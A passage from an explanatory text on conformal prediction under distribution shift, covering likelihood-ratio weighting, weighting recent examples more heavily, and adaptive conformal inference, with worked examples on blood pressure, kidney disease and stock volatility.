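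The capital can grow large even when coverage has fallen only a little. The evidence against exchangeability of the USPS digits was overwhelming, yet the error rate rose by only about three percentage points. The test can also react slowly to a late change. If the capital has fallen to 0.01 during a long stable period, it has to grow 2,000-fold to reach 20.

Because the true labels may arrive late or not at all, some tests compare only the features of old and new data, but a change in the features may be harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two such tests to several prediction tasks on business data from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both detected a change in every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it kept working.

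Counting empty sets doesn't require true labels, but it can miss a failure. In the kidney study, 53% of the boosted trees' sets were empty in Boston, compared with 3% in Vellore. The logistic regression had no empty sets in Boston because it gave every patient exactly one label, but that label was wrong for three quarters of them. Its coverage equals the share of Boston patients with kidney disease, which suggests that it predicted the disease for everyone.

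### Weighting by a known ratio

Covariate shift has an exact remedy if we know how much more common each kind of input has become. Let r(x) be the density of the features x in the new population divided by their density in the calibration population. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* introduced a weighted version of the conformal procedure, in which example i has the weight

w_i = r(X_i) / (r(X_1) + … + r(X_{n+1})).

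The threshold is the smallest calibration score t such that the calibration examples with scores up to t have a total weight of at least 1−α. If all the calibration examples have a total weight below 1−α, the threshold is infinite. The new example's weight therefore has the same role as the extra 1 in the ordinary n+1.

Suppose one patient in five is under 25 in the calibration population, but one in two at a new clinic. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for younger patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for older ones. Only the relative sizes matter, so a younger patient counts four times as much as an older one. These are five calibration patients, with the model's errors in predicting the change in their blood pressure:

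| Error (mmHg) | Age group | Relative weight | Running total if the new patient is older | Running total if the new patient is younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | older | 1 | 1/9 = 11% | 1/12 = 8% |
| 3 | older | 1 | 2/9 = 22% | 2/12 = 17% |
| 5 | older | 1 | 3/9 = 33% | 3/12 = 25% |
| 6 | older | 1 | 4/9 = 44% | 4/12 = 33% |
| 12 | younger | 4 | 8/9 = 89% | 8/12 = 67% |

At 60% confidence, the ordinary threshold is the fourth smallest error, 6 mmHg. The weighted threshold is 12 mmHg, because the running total of the weights first passes 60% at that error. At 80% confidence, the weighted threshold is still 12 mmHg for an older patient, but it is infinite for a younger one because the younger patient's own weight is a third of the total.

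If the examples are independent and r is correct and finite, the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1−α in the new population. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with a small change to the usual argument. Given the unordered bag of n+1 examples, example i is now the new one with probability w_i instead of 1/(n+1). By the definition of the threshold, the examples with scores at or below it have total weight at least 1−α.

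The ratio is usually unknown. An analyst can estimate it from unlabelled new examples, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, but errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. A more cautious method is to calculate the threshold for every plausible ratio and use the highest threshold. Coverage is then at least 1−α if the true ratio is one of those considered. But allowing every possible ratio amounts to requiring coverage at every input, which the previous section showed to be hopeless for continuous features.

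Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. It gives about 3.2 here, so the five weighted patients provide about as much information as 3.2 equally weighted ones. If the new population contains inputs that never occur in the old one, the ratio of new to old probability is infinite for those inputs, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

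For label shift, the same method uses the ratios of new to old label frequencies as weights. The new example's weight then depends on the candidate label, so each candidate has its own threshold. Calibrating each label separately, as in the previous section, does not require these ratios. If coverage is at least 90% for every label, it is at least 90% for any mixture of them, though the sets may be larger than necessary for the mixture that occurs.

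Neither method guarantees coverage when the appearance of each class changes. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study this case for unlabelled new data in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. They calibrate on the classifier's own labels for the new examples, partly randomizing those labels when the classifier is uncertain. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the old data and on the size of the shift. On three image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but gave larger sets.

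### Giving recent examples more weight

When data arrive over time, we may know only that recent examples resemble the next one more than old examples do. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The user fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, and the new example has a weight of 1. A common choice is w_i = ρ^{n+1−i} with ρ slightly below 1, so that each example counts a little less than the one after it. After dividing by the total,

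w̃_i = w_i / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n),

the procedure finds the threshold as before. For data with any joint distribution and a score that ignores order,

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) ≥ 1 − α − (w̃_1·d_1 + … + w̃_n·d_n).

Here d_i measures how much swapping example i with the new one changes the distribution of the dataset. It is the *total variation distance* between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

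In the proof, swapping the new example with example i changes the probability of coverage by at most the distance d_i. The weighted average of the swapped datasets' coverage over all n+1 positions is at least 1−α, so the original dataset's coverage can fall below 1−α by at most the weighted average of the distances.

Suppose we have 1,000 independent calibration examples, and the distribution changed abruptly before the last 200. Swapping one of those 200 with the new example does not change the joint distribution, so its d_i is 0. The table gives the guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 when the older 800 have d_i = 0.2 (a moderate change) and when they have d_i = 1 (the worst case).

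| Weights | Weight on the older 800 | Guarantee, moderate change | Guarantee, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 79.9% | 74.0% | 10.1% |
| ρ = 0.99 | 13.3% | 87.3% | 76.7% |

Weighting the examples by age again reduces the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.99, the 1,000 examples are equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted ones, so coverage varies more between calibration sets. The new example always has at least 1% of the total weight, so sets at 99% confidence contain every label, however long the history. A smaller ρ gives old data less weight and makes both problems worse.

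Since the distances are unknown, a user can't work out from the bound what coverage to expect. The bound can also be too pessimistic. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that only changes in the scores matter, and these may be much smaller than changes in high-dimensional features. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same kind of weights to conformal risk control.

Barber and Tibshirani showed in 2025 that both kinds of weighting are cases of one general theory, which also includes ordinary conformal prediction and the method that draws a random centre near the new input. In each case, we suppose we know part of the information about the data, such as the unordered bag of examples, and calculate a p-value from the probabilities of the possible orderings given that information. If the probabilities are exact, the usual guarantee holds. If they are approximate, the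 error rate can exceed α by at most a total variation distance that measures how inaccurate they are. The theory doesn't help when the change is arbitrary and nobody can approximate these probabilities.

### Adjusting the level after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to model the change. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference*, needs the true label after each prediction and uses it to adjust the error level for the next one:

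α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level used at step t, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the next level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

For any sequence of data whatever, even one that an opponent chooses, the share of errors in the first T predictions satisfies

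|share of errors − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (γT).

The proof relies on the level α_t staying between −γ and 1+γ. If α_t falls below 0, the prediction set contains every label, so it can't miss and the level rises. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. Over T steps, the level changes by γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. Since the level can't move far, the number of errors must stay close to αT.

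With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the bound after 1,000 predictions to 1.9 points, but the level fluctuates more, and the sets alternate between too small and too large.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, using a standard volatility model to predict the square of each day's return. They refitted the model to the latest 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over windows of 500 days. With a fixed level, coverage sometimes moved far from the 90% target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than we would expect if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 10%. The main comparison used four stocks for which the fixed level had clearly failed, but the adaptive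 method also performed well on the other eight they examined.

The guarantee covers only the long-run error rate, not any particular prediction. The useless method that returns either every label or an empty set would satisfy it too. Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this when a model has stopped working. In the Boston data, about 76% of the sets missed the correct diagnosis. If the misses continued at that rate, a level starting at 0.1 would fall by an average of about 0.0033 per patient with γ = 0.005. After about 25 patients it would be below 1/61. At that level, 60 calibration examples can't exclude any label, so the sets would contain both diagnoses. The same trade-off appeared in the COVID-19 study, where adaptive conformal inference restored overall coverage after a severe change but made the sets much less informative.

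A later variant adjusts the threshold on the scores directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

For the delivery times used earlier, with a threshold of 9.6 minutes, α = 0.1 and a step size η_t of 1 minute, a miss would raise the next threshold to 10.5 minutes and a success would lower it to 9.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a constant step size, the probability of coverage keeps swinging between near 0 and near 1, even for i.i.d. data. If the steps shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, this probability converges to 1−α, provided the distribution of the scores also converges. However, with smaller steps the threshold adapts more slowly if the data change later.

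Most of these methods use new labels only to adjust future prediction sets. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) also revises past predictions whenever a new label arrives, using fast leave-one-out formulas, so that all the scores reflect the latest model. In simulations and on real data, coverage stayed close to the target, and the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of earlier online methods.
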